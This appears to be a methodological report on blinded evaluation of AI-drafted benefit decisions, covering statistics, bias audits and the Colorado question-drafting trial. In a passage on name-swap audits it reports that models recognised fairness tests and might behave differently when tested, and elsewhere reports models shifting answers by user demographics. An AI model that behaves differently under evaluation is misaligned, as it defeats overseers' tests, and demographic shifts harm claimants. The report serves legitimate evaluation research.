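Each reviewer first lists the errors of fact or law in both drafts, citing the page of the file that proves each one, and then says which draft is better or that they are equal. This order makes the reviewer open the file before forming a preference. Reviewers also need a rule for ties, or they will declare ties to avoid hard choices. *WorkFactory* (2026) provides a rule for a language model acting as judge that people can use just as well. It allows a tie only if the two submissions are equivalent overall or the evidence cannot support a preference, not merely because they have different strengths.

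Once the system has locked these answers, the reviewer guesses which draft came from the software. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists had to say whether the material was AI-generated before they made their diagnosis, so they were thinking about authorship when they should not have been. In the study by He and colleagues, cardiologists guessed after making their assessments. Guessing afterwards also has a weakness, because a reviewer may infer that the better draft is the human one. Medical trials can reduce this problem by asking patients to guess their treatment soon after receiving it, before any benefit shows. But a reviewer sees a draft's style and quality at the same time, so the agency can never fully separate guesses based on style from guesses based on quality.

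Someone outside the review team keeps the list showing whether a person or the software wrote each draft until the reviewers have submitted all their answers. By then, the agency must have written down how it will count ties, which errors it considers serious and what result the software must achieve. Anyone who sets these rules after seeing the list can choose the ones that give the result they want.

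### Comparing drafts or scoring them

Magesh and colleagues had reviewers choose between two drafts rather than score each one against a rubric (a fixed list of criteria with points attached), as reviewers do in the federal quality reviews. Comparison suited their question, which was whether the tool made drafts better than they would otherwise have been. Questionnaires can also be better or worse in many ways at once, and asking reviewers which one they would rather send makes them judge each one as a whole. Comparison also meant that the researchers did not have to define good fact-finding themselves.

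Some evidence supports ranking over scoring. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,156 applications to a Canadian health research fund. Reviewers scored each application on set criteria, then adjusted the resulting order by hand. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the applications rather than the reviewers. Reliability was 0.54 with scores and 0.59 with ranks for judgments of the applicants' records, and 0.25 with scores and 0.38 with ranks for judgments of the research plans, where reviewers disagreed more.

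These figures support replacing the rubric less strongly than they may appear to. The reviewers ranked applications they had just scored, so the criteria had already shaped the ranking. They also ordered about ten at a time, which is a different task from choosing between two drafts. *A new approach to grant review assessments* cites more relevant psychological studies, in which people were more consistent when comparing two things than when scoring each one. But it too favors scoring first and ranking afterwards.

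Unlike a bare preference, a rubric shows why a draft lost, for instance because it left out the employer's statement, and allows both drafts to fail. Without a rubric, two reviewers can choose the same draft for incompatible reasons and nobody will notice. Blinding also works with rubrics. *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials* (1996) found that reviewers gave lower and more consistent scores in blind assessments than in open ones. The list of errors that reviewers complete before choosing is a short rubric, and an agency that already has trained scorers could use its full rubric.

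### The preference share and its margin

Each pair in the invented test has a first and a second reviewer. The first reviewers prefer the machine draft in 90 pairs and the human draft in 80, and call 30 equal. Leaving out the ties, the machine's preference share is

p = wins ÷ (wins + losses) = 90 ÷ 170 = 52.9%.

Another 200 claims would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, with n for the number of pairs counted, is

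p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which here gives 45.4 to 60.4 percent. The data are compatible with software that is clearly better than the caseworkers and with software that is somewhat worse.

The treatment of ties substantially changes the headline figure. Patwardhan and colleagues counted ties together with wins, and reported that the best model they tested matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Counted this way, the machine in the invented example scores 60 percent, but its lead is only five points because the caseworkers score 55 percent by the same method.

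| Treatment of the 30 ties | Machine's share | 95% interval | Interval with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 52.9% | 45.4–60.4% | 42.3–63.6% |
| Half a win for each side | 52.5% | 46.1–58.9% | 43.5–61.5% |
| Added to the machine's wins | 60.0% | 53.2–66.8% | 50.4–69.6% |

The agency may accept drafts that are nearly as good as its caseworkers' if the software saves enough time. A non-inferiority margin sets how much worse the drafts can be, and the software passes if its whole interval lies above the margin. With a margin of 45 percent and ties left out, the agency accepts that reviewers who have a preference may choose the caseworker's draft up to 55 times in 100. In the invented example, the software passes because its lower limit is 45.4 percent. If one of its 90 wins had gone to the caseworker instead, the lower limit would have been 44.8 percent and the software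 would have failed.

The result in cardiology was much clearer. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8 percent of the software's estimates and 27.2 percent of the sonographers'. The size of the margin that He and colleagues had fixed in advance did not affect the outcome, because the whole interval for the difference, from 7.7 to 13.2 percentage points, favored the software.

An agency expecting a closer result has to justify its margin, and one way is to measure how much people differ among themselves. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a validation on 602 heart scans in which software disagreed less with any human reader than the three readers did with one another. A benefits agency could have its reviewers compare drafts by different caseworkers without knowing who wrote them. If the weakest caseworker whose work the agency still accepts wins 45 percent of those comparisons,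 setting the margin at 45 percent holds the software to the standard already applied to staff.

### Verdicts that are not independent

The interval of 45.4 to 60.4 percent assumes 170 independent verdicts, but they come from only ten people. A reviewer who likes thorough drafts will tend to choose the longer one in pair after pair, and if the software writes at length, that taste adds a run of wins. Replacing her with a colleague who likes brevity could turn many of them into losses. The design effect measures how much such clustering inflates the variance of the result:

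design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of verdicts per reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same reviewer. With 17 verdicts each and a correlation of only 0.0625, the design effect is 2. The 170 verdicts then carry as much information as 85 independent ones, and the interval widens by a factor of √2, running from 42.3 to 63.6 percent. The machine now fails the 45 percent margin because the lower end of the interval is below it. The test was too small to show whether the machine is worse than the caseworkers, since the interval also extends far above 50 percent.

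Adding more cases would barely help if the same ten people judged them. At this correlation, they can never provide more information than 160 independent verdicts, however many pairs they read. To pass the margin with a share of 52.9 percent, they would need to give about 2,800 preferences. Twenty reviewers could do it with 14 each, or 280 in all. An agency short of specialist staff would do well to borrow reviewers from other offices before it draws a larger sample.

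Drafts by the same author also resemble each other, so Magesh and colleagues adjusted their error estimates for the pair of adjudicators whose drafts the reviewers were comparing. Verdicts on the same case are related too. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output. This produced 1,980 comparisons per model, but they covered only 220 tasks.

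Even without clustering, 200 pairs are few for a margin so close to equality. If the software and the caseworkers were equally good, the agency would need about 785 pairs in which the reviewer preferred one draft to have an 80 percent chance of passing the margin. A design effect of 2 would double the number of pairs needed.

### Agreement between reviewers

Suppose the second reviewers also choose the machine draft 90 times, the human draft 80 times and a tie 30 times, and agree with the first reviewers on 130 of the 200 pairs. Agreement of 65 percent sounds respectable, but reviewers choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 38.5 percent of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

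κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.65 − 0.385) ÷ (1 − 0.385), or 0.43. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance can lower the agreement figure considerably. In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026), a study of replies to academic reviewers, the majority of three experts agreed with a model judge on 78 percent of pairs, which gave a kappa of 0.56. If the experts in *The Alien Space of Science* chose each report about half the time, their 58 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.16.

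Kappa may be low because the reviewers are careless, the instructions are vague, or the two drafts are about equally good, in which case even careful reviewers will split almost at random. The agency can test this by adding some pairs in which one draft is plainly worse. If reviewers agree on those pairs and split on the rest, the low kappa shows that the other drafts are close in quality. If they split on the added pairs too, the preference share is weak evidence of which drafts are better. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two reviewers can share the same mistaken view of the law.

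### Checking the blinding

The reviewers' guesses show whether the blinding held. Suppose the first reviewers identify the machine draft correctly in 70 pairs and wrongly in 50, and answer "don't know" in 80. The most common measure, the Bang index, is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers = (70 − 50) ÷ 200 = 0.10.

An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, and an index of 1 means that every reviewer identified the author. By convention, values between −0.2 and 0.2 indicate good blinding. The invented test falls within this range, but with 200 answers its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so moderate unblinding remains possible. In the cardiology trial, which had far more data, the cardiologists guessed right in 1,130 cases, guessed wrong in 845 and were unsure in 1,520. The index was below 0.1 for both the software's and the sonographers' estimates.

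When reviewers judge single drafts, the Bang index has to be calculated separately for human and machine drafts, which can make it misleading. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, give the example of an acupuncture trial in which most patients believed they had received the real treatment, 33 of 44 in the real group and 36 of 45 in the sham group. The indices were 0.50 and −0.60, which suggests that the blinding failed, even though the patients' beliefs hardly depended on which treatment they had received. Guesses would look much the same in an office where everyone suspects that software wrote every draft. Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler index, which for drafts would be the share of machine drafts that reviewers attribute to the machine, minus the share of human drafts they attribute to it. For the acupuncture trial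 it is −0.05. Paired comparison largely avoids the problem, because a reviewer who makes one guess per pair cannot attribute both drafts to the machine.

"Don't know" answers are hard for any blinding index to handle. The older James index, which runs from 0 to 1, gives a perfect 1 if everyone answers "don't know", but also if everyone guesses wrong. In one heart trial that Petroff and colleagues cite, 29 percent of patients at one site and 72 percent at another answered "don't know" to the same question, presumably because the staff worded it differently. Petroff and colleagues would drop the option and make everyone guess. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) object that forced guesses hide real uncertainty and that some people will not answer at all. As a workable compromise, one trial of cholesterol drugs allowed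 "don't know" but then asked those who had chosen it to guess anyway.

The index has no pass/fail cut-off. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend reporting it with its interval. If the index is high, the agency can at least compare the preference share in pairs where reviewers guessed right with the share in the other pairs.

### How rare errors escape the test

A preference share describes ordinary quality, but an agency will also worry about the occasional ruling that is seriously wrong, such as one that denies benefits under a repealed provision. Suppose reviewers find no serious error in any of the 200 machine drafts. If the true rate of serious error were 1.5 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5 percent. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it does not rule out lower rates. Dividing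 3 by the number of drafts gives approximately the same limit. For an agency that issues 100,000 determinations a year, a rate of 1.5 percent would mean 1,500 seriously wrong ones.

Comparing two low rates is harder still. Suppose caseworkers make a serious error in 1 percent of drafts and the software in 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the agency needs

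n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)²,

or about 2,300 drafts from each author. Reviewers would expect to find some 23 serious errors in one set and 46 in the other. A large state that reviews 100 determinations a quarter, the federal minimum, would take nearly six years to get through 2,300. A test of 200 pairs can't tell an agency whether the software has doubled its rate of serious errors.

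The agency can find some errors that a random sample of 200 would probably miss. It can draw more heavily from the kinds of case in which a serious error is likely, or have a clerk or a simple program check every draft for particular faults, such as a citation of a provision that no longer exists. Neither method gives an overall error rate.

### Better than the other draft, or correct

All these calculations take the reviewers' verdicts as given. A reviewer asked to choose between two bad drafts will usually choose one. Suppose that in 18 of the 200 pairs, both the caseworker and the software apply an outdated rule on quitting for health reasons. The shared error gives neither draft an advantage, so reviewers still pick winners in those pairs. If the reviewers learned the same outdated rule, they will not list it as an error either.

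*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on freelance projects, measures absolute and relative quality separately. It reports how often a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and how AI systems rank against each other. A system could lead the ranking and still produce work that clients would mostly reject. For tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a professional, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", but in about 29 percent of ratings the experts judged the work unusable or worse, including about 3 percent in which they called it catastrophic. An agency needs to know how bad the losing drafts are, and it should also check the winning drafts, because a draft can beat a poor rival and still be unfit to send.

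Small edits by an official don't show that a draft was correct either. The cardiologists' final figures differed from the first estimate by about 3 or 4 percentage points on average, but from an earlier cardiologist's independent reading of the same scan by 6 or 7. He et al. take this as a sign of anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a first figure. They could use the earlier reading as a standard because neither the software nor the sonographer had influenced it. The final figures were closer to that standard when the software made the first estimate, differing by 6.3 points on average, compared with 7.2 when the sonographer did.

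For written decisions, such a standard has to come from answers established beforehand. Appeal rulings provide some of these answers at no extra cost, but people tend to appeal unusual or doubtful cases. For a representative set, a panel of senior lawyers could agree on the right outcome and the necessary grounds for each sampled case before anybody sees a draft. Reviewers then mark each draft against the panel's answer, so the human and machine drafts can both fail. The panel can also be wrong, but it has more time than a reviewer and no draft to influence it.

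Examinations already work this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an examining committee marked machine-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The researchers also gave the answers to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, together with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave much higher marks than the committee for legal provisions and logic, and largely missed the weaknesses the committee had found. A current model may well do better, but an agency that wanted to save time with an automated marker would first have to compare its marks with those of human markers.

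The agency uses known answers to test the drafts and planted errors to test the reviewers. To plant the errors, it takes drafts that the panel has approved and alters one thing in each. It might change the date on which the claimant quit, cite the wrong provision or leave out a doctor's letter. It must do this equally often in human and machine drafts, or reviewers could use the errors to guess who wrote a draft. It must also leave the altered drafts out of the preference share. The agency should use closed cases for this test, because a planted error that the reviewer missed in a live case could end up in the decision.

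Suppose the reviewers find 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70 percent. If they miss real errors as often as planted ones, the highest error rate compatible with their clean result on the 200 machine drafts rises from 1.5 to about 2.1 percent. Even that may be too low, since reviewers probably read more carefully in a test than in ordinary work, and a wrong date is easier to plant and to spot than a subtle misreading of the law.

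## What a blind review can show about bias

Some mistakes and biases appear in both human and machine drafts and mainly affect one group of applicants. For example, caseworkers may doubt claimants who write in broken English, and software trained on their past decisions may learn the same bias. Reviewers who compare the two drafts then find the same refusal in both.

### Three biases in one verdict

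A reviewer's verdict on a pair of drafts can reflect the reviewer's feelings about machines, a draft's unfairness to a group of applicants, and the reviewer's prejudice about that group. Hiding whether a person or a machine wrote each draft removes only the bias for or against machines. A draft that refuses an applicant because of a foreign name is just as unfair when its author is hidden, and a prejudiced reviewer can still see the name.

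Blinding could indirectly reduce prejudice a little, because a reviewer who wants to refuse a claimant can no longer use the computer's recommendation as an excuse. It could also make matters worse, because a reviewer who dislikes software might reject an unfair refusal in open review only because a machine drafted it, but may let it pass if she doesn't know the source.

### The ten claimants both drafts refuse

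An invented agency has 100 claimants in each of two groups, A and B, and 60 people in each group qualify for benefits. Caseworkers' drafts grant all 60 eligible claims in group A but only 50 in group B, and a model trained on these decisions refuses the same ten eligible people. The table also includes a stricter model, which refuses ten more. No ineligible claimant receives benefits.

| | Qualify | Granted by caseworkers | Granted by the trained model | Granted by the stricter model |
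|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Group B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The caseworkers and the trained model reach the same outcome in all 200 cases. If their drafts are equally well written, the preference share will be close to 50 percent, and the agency will conclude that the software is as good as its staff. That is correct, but the staff and the software both wrongly refuse one in six eligible claimants in group B. A reviewer who lists errors before choosing a draft may notice that both drafts are wrong, but only if she does not share the belief behind the refusals.

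If the trained model refused a different ten eligible people in group B, fair reviewers would prefer the human draft in ten of the disputed cases and the machine draft in the other ten, so the preference share would still be 50 percent. But all 20 disagreements would be in group B, and the reviewers would always choose the draft that grants benefits. An analyst who looked at the disagreements would find the bias, which the preference share does not show.

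The stricter model refuses the original ten and ten more eligible people, so its drafts differ in outcome from the caseworkers' in ten cases. Fair reviewers prefer the human draft in all ten. If they split evenly on the other 190, the model's share is 47.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 41 to 54 percent, so the shortfall from 50 percent could easily be due to chance. The ten disagreements are much stronger evidence, because reviewers who chose at random would side with the caseworkers in all ten only about once in 1,000 tests.

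Reviewers who share the stricter model's bias regard ten grants in the human drafts as wrongful. They prefer the machine draft in those cases, which raises the machine's share of preferences to 52.5 percent and puts the more biased author ahead. Reviewers who share only the caseworkers' bias would catch the ten additional refusals but miss the original ten, which look like normal practice to them. Senior staff who used to be caseworkers in the same office seem especially likely to judge this way.

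### Results by group

The simplest remedy is to report results separately for each group. A table of grants by group shows a gap even if no reviewer noticed one. The agency has to record each claimant's group, preferably outside the file that reviewers read, and stratify the sample by group, as Magesh and colleagues did.

A sample of 100 per group is small for this purpose. The caseworkers' gap of ten percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −4 to 24 points. The agency would need about 385 claimants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

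A gap in grants does not prove bias either. In practice, nobody knows in advance how many people in each group qualify. If only 50 people in group B qualified, rather than 60, the caseworkers' figures could be exactly right. Equal grant rates can also hide bias, as they would if 70 people in group B qualified but the agency granted 60 claims in each group. Statistical audits of outcomes across a whole caseload have the same problem.

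Officials can also create a gap between groups through how they use the drafts. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) cites research on a risk assessment tool for bail decisions in Kentucky, which benefited white defendants more than Black ones. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more in response to the tool than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges' own discretion. Benefits offices could produce a similar gap if some accepted generous drafts and others rewrote them, so an agency should report results by group for signed decisions as well as for drafts.

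### Masking the applicant

Masking means removing names, nationality, gender and similar details from a file. If the agency masks files before drafting, those details can't influence the caseworker or the model. Masking them before review limits the reviewers' prejudice. If the caseworkers had refused the ten people in group B because of their names, reviewers with masked files would not have that reason to agree.

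Masked details can still influence a decision through other information. *Measuring racial discrimination in algorithms* tested a bail algorithm for New York City that was trained without data on race or ethnicity. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the overall racial gap in its recommendations. In a benefits file, an address or a former employer could similarly stand in for race.

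Free text is harder to mask than a form. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine openly available models that the prose of a résumé can reveal demographic identity even with the identifying details removed. A claimant's account of why she left her job would probably reveal at least as much.

Models may also respond to such clues. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose demographic characteristics they knew and added new questions after them, as if the same person were asking. Some questions asked whether the user was eligible for a US government benefit and gave all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference.

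Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen3, and both models changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in all five fields, which included medicine and law. In some fields, they did so on more than half of the questions. Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama 3 on questions about benefits. But the study counted any statistically detectable change, however small. Different groups of people also talk to chatbots about different subjects, so the effect may not come from writing style alone. Still, removing the name from a file doesn't guarantee that the writer's identity won't affect a model's answer.

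Masking can also remove facts needed for the decision. An official cannot assess a claim that someone quit because of pregnancy or harassment over her religion without knowing about the pregnancy or the religion. The agency therefore has to choose what to mask for each type of case. It should also keep the original details elsewhere, because it needs them to report results by group.

### Files that differ in one detail

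An altered-file test shows directly whether a detail affects a decision. The tester makes copies of a file that are identical except for one marker of group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. Economists first used the method on human employers, who called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, even though the résumés were otherwise identical.

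For yes-or-no decisions, the result is the difference between the shares granted under each name. If an agency runs each of 200 files under two names, and eight succeed only with the group A name and two only with the group B name, the gap is (8 − 2) ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points. Chance alone would split ten changed outcomes at least this unevenly about 11 percent of the time, so the agency would need more files. It should also run some files twice under the same name to measure how much the answers vary without a name change.

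A test of software can include more draft decisions than any agency could ask its caseworkers to write. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés with Black and white names for each of fourteen models, and 48,048 pairs with male and female names for each of thirteen.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 12 files each from hiring, lending and emergency care. They put each file under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender, and sent 40,726 requests in total. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. In shortlisting for jobs, for example, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points,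 which was compatible with no gap.

This is encouraging, but the test could have missed small effects. To check their method, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Other studies have found disparities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one that used more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found that models favored white female-sounding names. These studies used different models, questions and files, so no single result settles whether an agency's own tool is fair.

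The design of a test can also affect its result as much as race does. In the rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, which is at least about as large as the biggest effect for any group. When four files were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. In response to an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of cases. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test than when it processes ordinary claims, so an agency should mix altered files in with normal ones and never submit the copies side by side.

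Each file must also appear equally often under each group's names. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found a penalty of 0.01 points for Black names when they compared names on the same applications. The penalty had first appeared to be 0.32 points because the Black names were on weaker applications.

A name is only one marker of group membership. If caseworkers refuse claimants in group B for giving short answers in a second language, changing the name will not change the decision. The tester would have to write all the same facts in both fluent and less fluent English. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that the choice of marker can change the conclusion, so an agency should test several.

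Decision drafts can also contain bias that does not change a yes-or-no decision. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* tested two models' summaries of case notes. Llama 3 showed no measurable difference by gender, but Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health more often for men. It also described men more directly, with phrases such as "he is disabled", while it might describe a woman as having "health needs". Someone deciding how much care to provide could easily underestimate the woman's needs.

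A blind reviewer would probably miss a difference in how a model describes women and men. Nothing is obviously wrong with a summary that says a woman has health needs, and the reviewer never sees how the model would have described a man with the same notes. Someone would have to compare summaries across files to see the bias.

Altered files can test the reviewers too. The agency gives half of them a file and a draft refusal under a group A name, and the other half the same documents under a group B name. If reviewers approve the refusal more often under the group B name, they have a bias of their own, and the agency should not rely on their verdicts about that group. A convincing result requires many reviewers or many files, because reviewers also differ for other reasons.

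### A standard from outside the office

Decisions can treat groups equally and still be wrong. Suppose a program ignored the files and granted benefits by lottery to 60 of the 100 people in each group. The grant rates would be equal, and changing the names would make no systematic difference. Yet on average, the lottery would refuse 24 of the 60 eligible people in each group and pay 24 who did not qualify.

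Narayanan makes a similar criticism of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the software identifies good employees. A tool could pass a bias audit even if its scores were equally inaccurate for applicants of every race. He cites a test in which a video analysis tool gave an applicant much higher scores after testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same video.

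An agency can address both problems by checking the drafts against a panel's agreed answers, as in a test of overall accuracy. The panel should work from files masked as far as the law allows, and the agency should then compare errors by group. In the invented example, the caseworkers wrongly refuse none of the 60 eligible people in group A and 10 of the 60 in group B. The stricter model wrongly refuses 20 of the 60 in group B.

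Knowing the correct answers also makes a small sample more informative. The gap between the caseworkers' grant rates, 60 and 50 percent, could plausibly be due to chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between no wrongful refusals among 60 people and ten among 60, because it would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.1 percent of the time. The panel's answers would also reveal favoritism, such as grants to people in group A who don't qualify.

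The panel may share the office's bias. Masking helps if the bias concerns names or nationality, but not if everyone on the panel learned to distrust the same kind of evidence. An agency could include appeal judges or claimants' lawyers on the panel, since they are more likely to question the office's habits.

### Whether the Copenhagen model would find hidden bias

Olsen and colleagues suggested that their model could help detect hidden biases. Slosser repeated the suggestion in 2022, writing that software for finding past decisions allows analysis across large numbers of them, which could improve the detection of hidden biases and other deficiencies "that would otherwise not be discoverable". The claim is therefore based mainly on searching past decisions rather than on the blind choice between drafts.

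Such a search could reveal inconsistency, such as a case where two parents have children with the same illness and similar medical records, but only one parent received compensation. If the refusals in such pairs fall mostly on one group, the agency has good reason to investigate. But if the office has always refused people like the ten in group B, a search for similar cases will mainly return earlier refusals, which make the new refusal look consistent.

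Double drafting could expose a caseworker who is harsher than her colleagues. Suppose the office grants 50 of every 100 claims in group B, but she grants only 30. A model trained on everyone's decisions would grant about 50, so her drafts would repeatedly differ from the model's in the same direction. The comparison could also expose a bias that the model acquired on its own, such as a response to punctuation in the case notes. In both cases, someone has to analyze the disagreements by group, which the proposal does not require.

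The bias that a model shares with its office is harder to find, and under the proposal every wrongful refusal an official signs would put that bias back into the training data. Slosser's phrase "otherwise not be discoverable" is also too strong, because comparing results by group or having a panel work from masked files could reveal this bias without an algorithm that drafts decisions.

Even if fair officials notice a bias, it may largely remain in the new training data. Suppose the stricter model drafts decisions on 1,000 claims from group B and grants 40 percent of them. Caseworkers also draft decisions on 100 of these claims, and fair officials correctly prefer the human draft wherever the two disagree, so they grant 50 of those 100. If officials sign the model's drafts unchanged in the other 900 cases, they grant another 360. The new training data then contains 410 grants, compared with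 400 without the caseworkers' drafts, although 600 people qualify. The agency would also have to correct the refusals in the other 900 cases or leave those decisions out of the training data.

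## The Colorado trial in unemployment insurance

In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested whether a language model helps adjudicators write follow-up questions, for example when a worker and an employer disagree about how the job ended. Blinded reviewers judged the drafted questions, which come much earlier in a case than the decisions in the Copenhagen proposal. Nobody in the trial decided whether a claimant was eligible, and nobody answered the questions because the claims were old.

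The project's aim was broader at first. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues wrote in an early account for the US Department of Labor that they also wanted to find out whether software could separate claims that need further fact-finding from those that an adjudicator can decide at once. After watching adjudicators at work, they settled on question drafting because the task was tedious and new staff found it hard. A thorough first set of questions might also save a claimant weeks of further correspondence.

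### A small model inside the agency's systems

Colorado's labor department required all claims data to stay in its own secure computing environment. This ruled out commercial models that run on an outside company's computers, so the researchers used open models, which an agency can download and run itself. The finished tool consisted of two versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. The researchers used a LLaMA model almost nine times as large to prepare the training data.

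The researchers fine-tuned the small model to draft questions, training it further on examples of the task. Each example needed a claim, an instruction such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11", and the questions an adjudicator had written. The agency's records contained claims and questions but no instructions, because adjudicators had never had a machine to instruct. The researchers therefore used larger models to write instructions that could have produced the real questions.

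The questions came only from adjudicators whom managers had named as among the most experienced. The larger LLaMA model then corrected the grammar and made vague questions more specific. The small model was trained on 46,000 such examples, so it learned to imitate edited versions of experienced adjudicators' questions.

The trial results apply to this model and this training, and a stronger system could do better or worse. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford laboratory, tested four more powerful systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2, on 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. In just over half, the researchers had left out facts that an adjudicator would need. With ordinary instructions, the systems answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete questions correctly. On average, they recognized only 15 percent of the incomplete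 ones as incomplete and decided the rest anyway.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 8 percent of the incomplete cases. It recognized 89 percent when the researchers had it list the legal requirements, check each one against the facts and review the result before deciding. Noticing that a fact is missing is the first step towards asking about it, so a tool built on a stronger model might suggest much better topics than Colorado's did. But the improvement came from how the researchers organized the task, and an agency that only bought a newer model might see little of it. Afane and colleagues did not test question drafting, and they created the gaps by deleting facts from complete cases, whereas real files contain vague and conflicting accounts.

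### Two hundred old claims

Magesh and colleagues drew the trial's 200 claims from 94,279 cases, filed since 2022, that had begun with the worker quitting. They stratified the sample by whether the employer had replied and whether the original adjudicator had asked further questions. They excluded any case that one of the trial's eight adjudicators had originally handled.

Each claim went to four of the eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. The adjudicators worked through ten claims a week and alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it. The US Department of Labor had committed to a trial of at least five weeks, after which the adjudicators continued at their own pace. They produced 788 drafts instead of the planned 800 because one adjudicator was promoted midway and did not finish.

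Adjudicators alternated weekly between working with the tool and without it, so each person's strengths affected both sets of drafts. They differed so much from one another that comparing one group with the tool to another without it would have required far more people than the agency could spare. But an adjudicator who has seen the tool's topics one week may remember them the next, when she is supposed to be working without it. This would improve her unaided drafts and make the tool appear to add less than it does. Adjudicators who started without the tool had not yet seen its topics in their first week, but the researchers do not report those drafts separately.

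Six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management reviewed the draft questionnaires. They saw the claim as the adjudicators had seen it, then two drafts side by side, and judged which would be better to send to a real recipient. They answered on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one draft to a strong preference for the other. If an adjudicator had decided to ask nothing, the reviewers judged that decision as if it were a draft.

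The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons in all. They saw the assisted and unaided drafts from the trial, machine drafts that no adjudicator had edited, and the questionnaires that the agency had sent when it first handled the claims.

### What the reviewers preferred

| Comparison | Verdicts | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted and unaided | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
| Machine and historical | 90 | Machine 54%, equal 14%, historical 31% | 0.1 |
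| Unaided and historical | 105 | Unaided 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |
| Assisted and machine | 202 | Strong preference for assisted | below 0.001 |

If the reviewers had no real preference between assisted and unaided drafts, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be 0.37 (the p-value), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool may still have affected quality, but 750 verdicts are enough to make a large average effect unlikely. If about 15 percent were ties and the design effect was 2, the margin of error on the preference share would be five or six percentage points either way.

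The tool did not save time either. Adjudicators finished their drafts four seconds faster on average when they used it (p = 0.8). They handled slightly more of the easy claims very quickly, because the tool helped them confirm that they needed to ask little. On complicated claims, the tool reduced typing, but adjudicators used the time saved to edit the model's questions until the questions addressed the important points.

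Assisted questionnaires were longer, averaging 4.3 questions compared with 3.8 (p=0.002). Zeichner and colleagues had worried that making questions easy to produce would tempt adjudicators to send unnecessary ones. By one measure this did not happen, since adjudicators decided to ask questions in 87 percent of claims both with and without the tool. The researchers had also hoped the tool would help adjudicators identify claims that needed no questions, but the equal rates give no sign that it did.

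Adjudicators clearly improved on the model's drafts. They sent a draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it and wrote a new one 1 percent of the time, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions. Magesh and colleagues conclude that neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion played much of a part. The editing is good evidence that adjudicators did not reject the tool wholesale, but it is weaker evidence against automation bias, because an adjudicator can reword five questions and still not notice that the model has left out the sixth. Reviewers' verdicts on the unchanged drafts alone would help show whether adjudicators were correct or careless in leaving them as they were.

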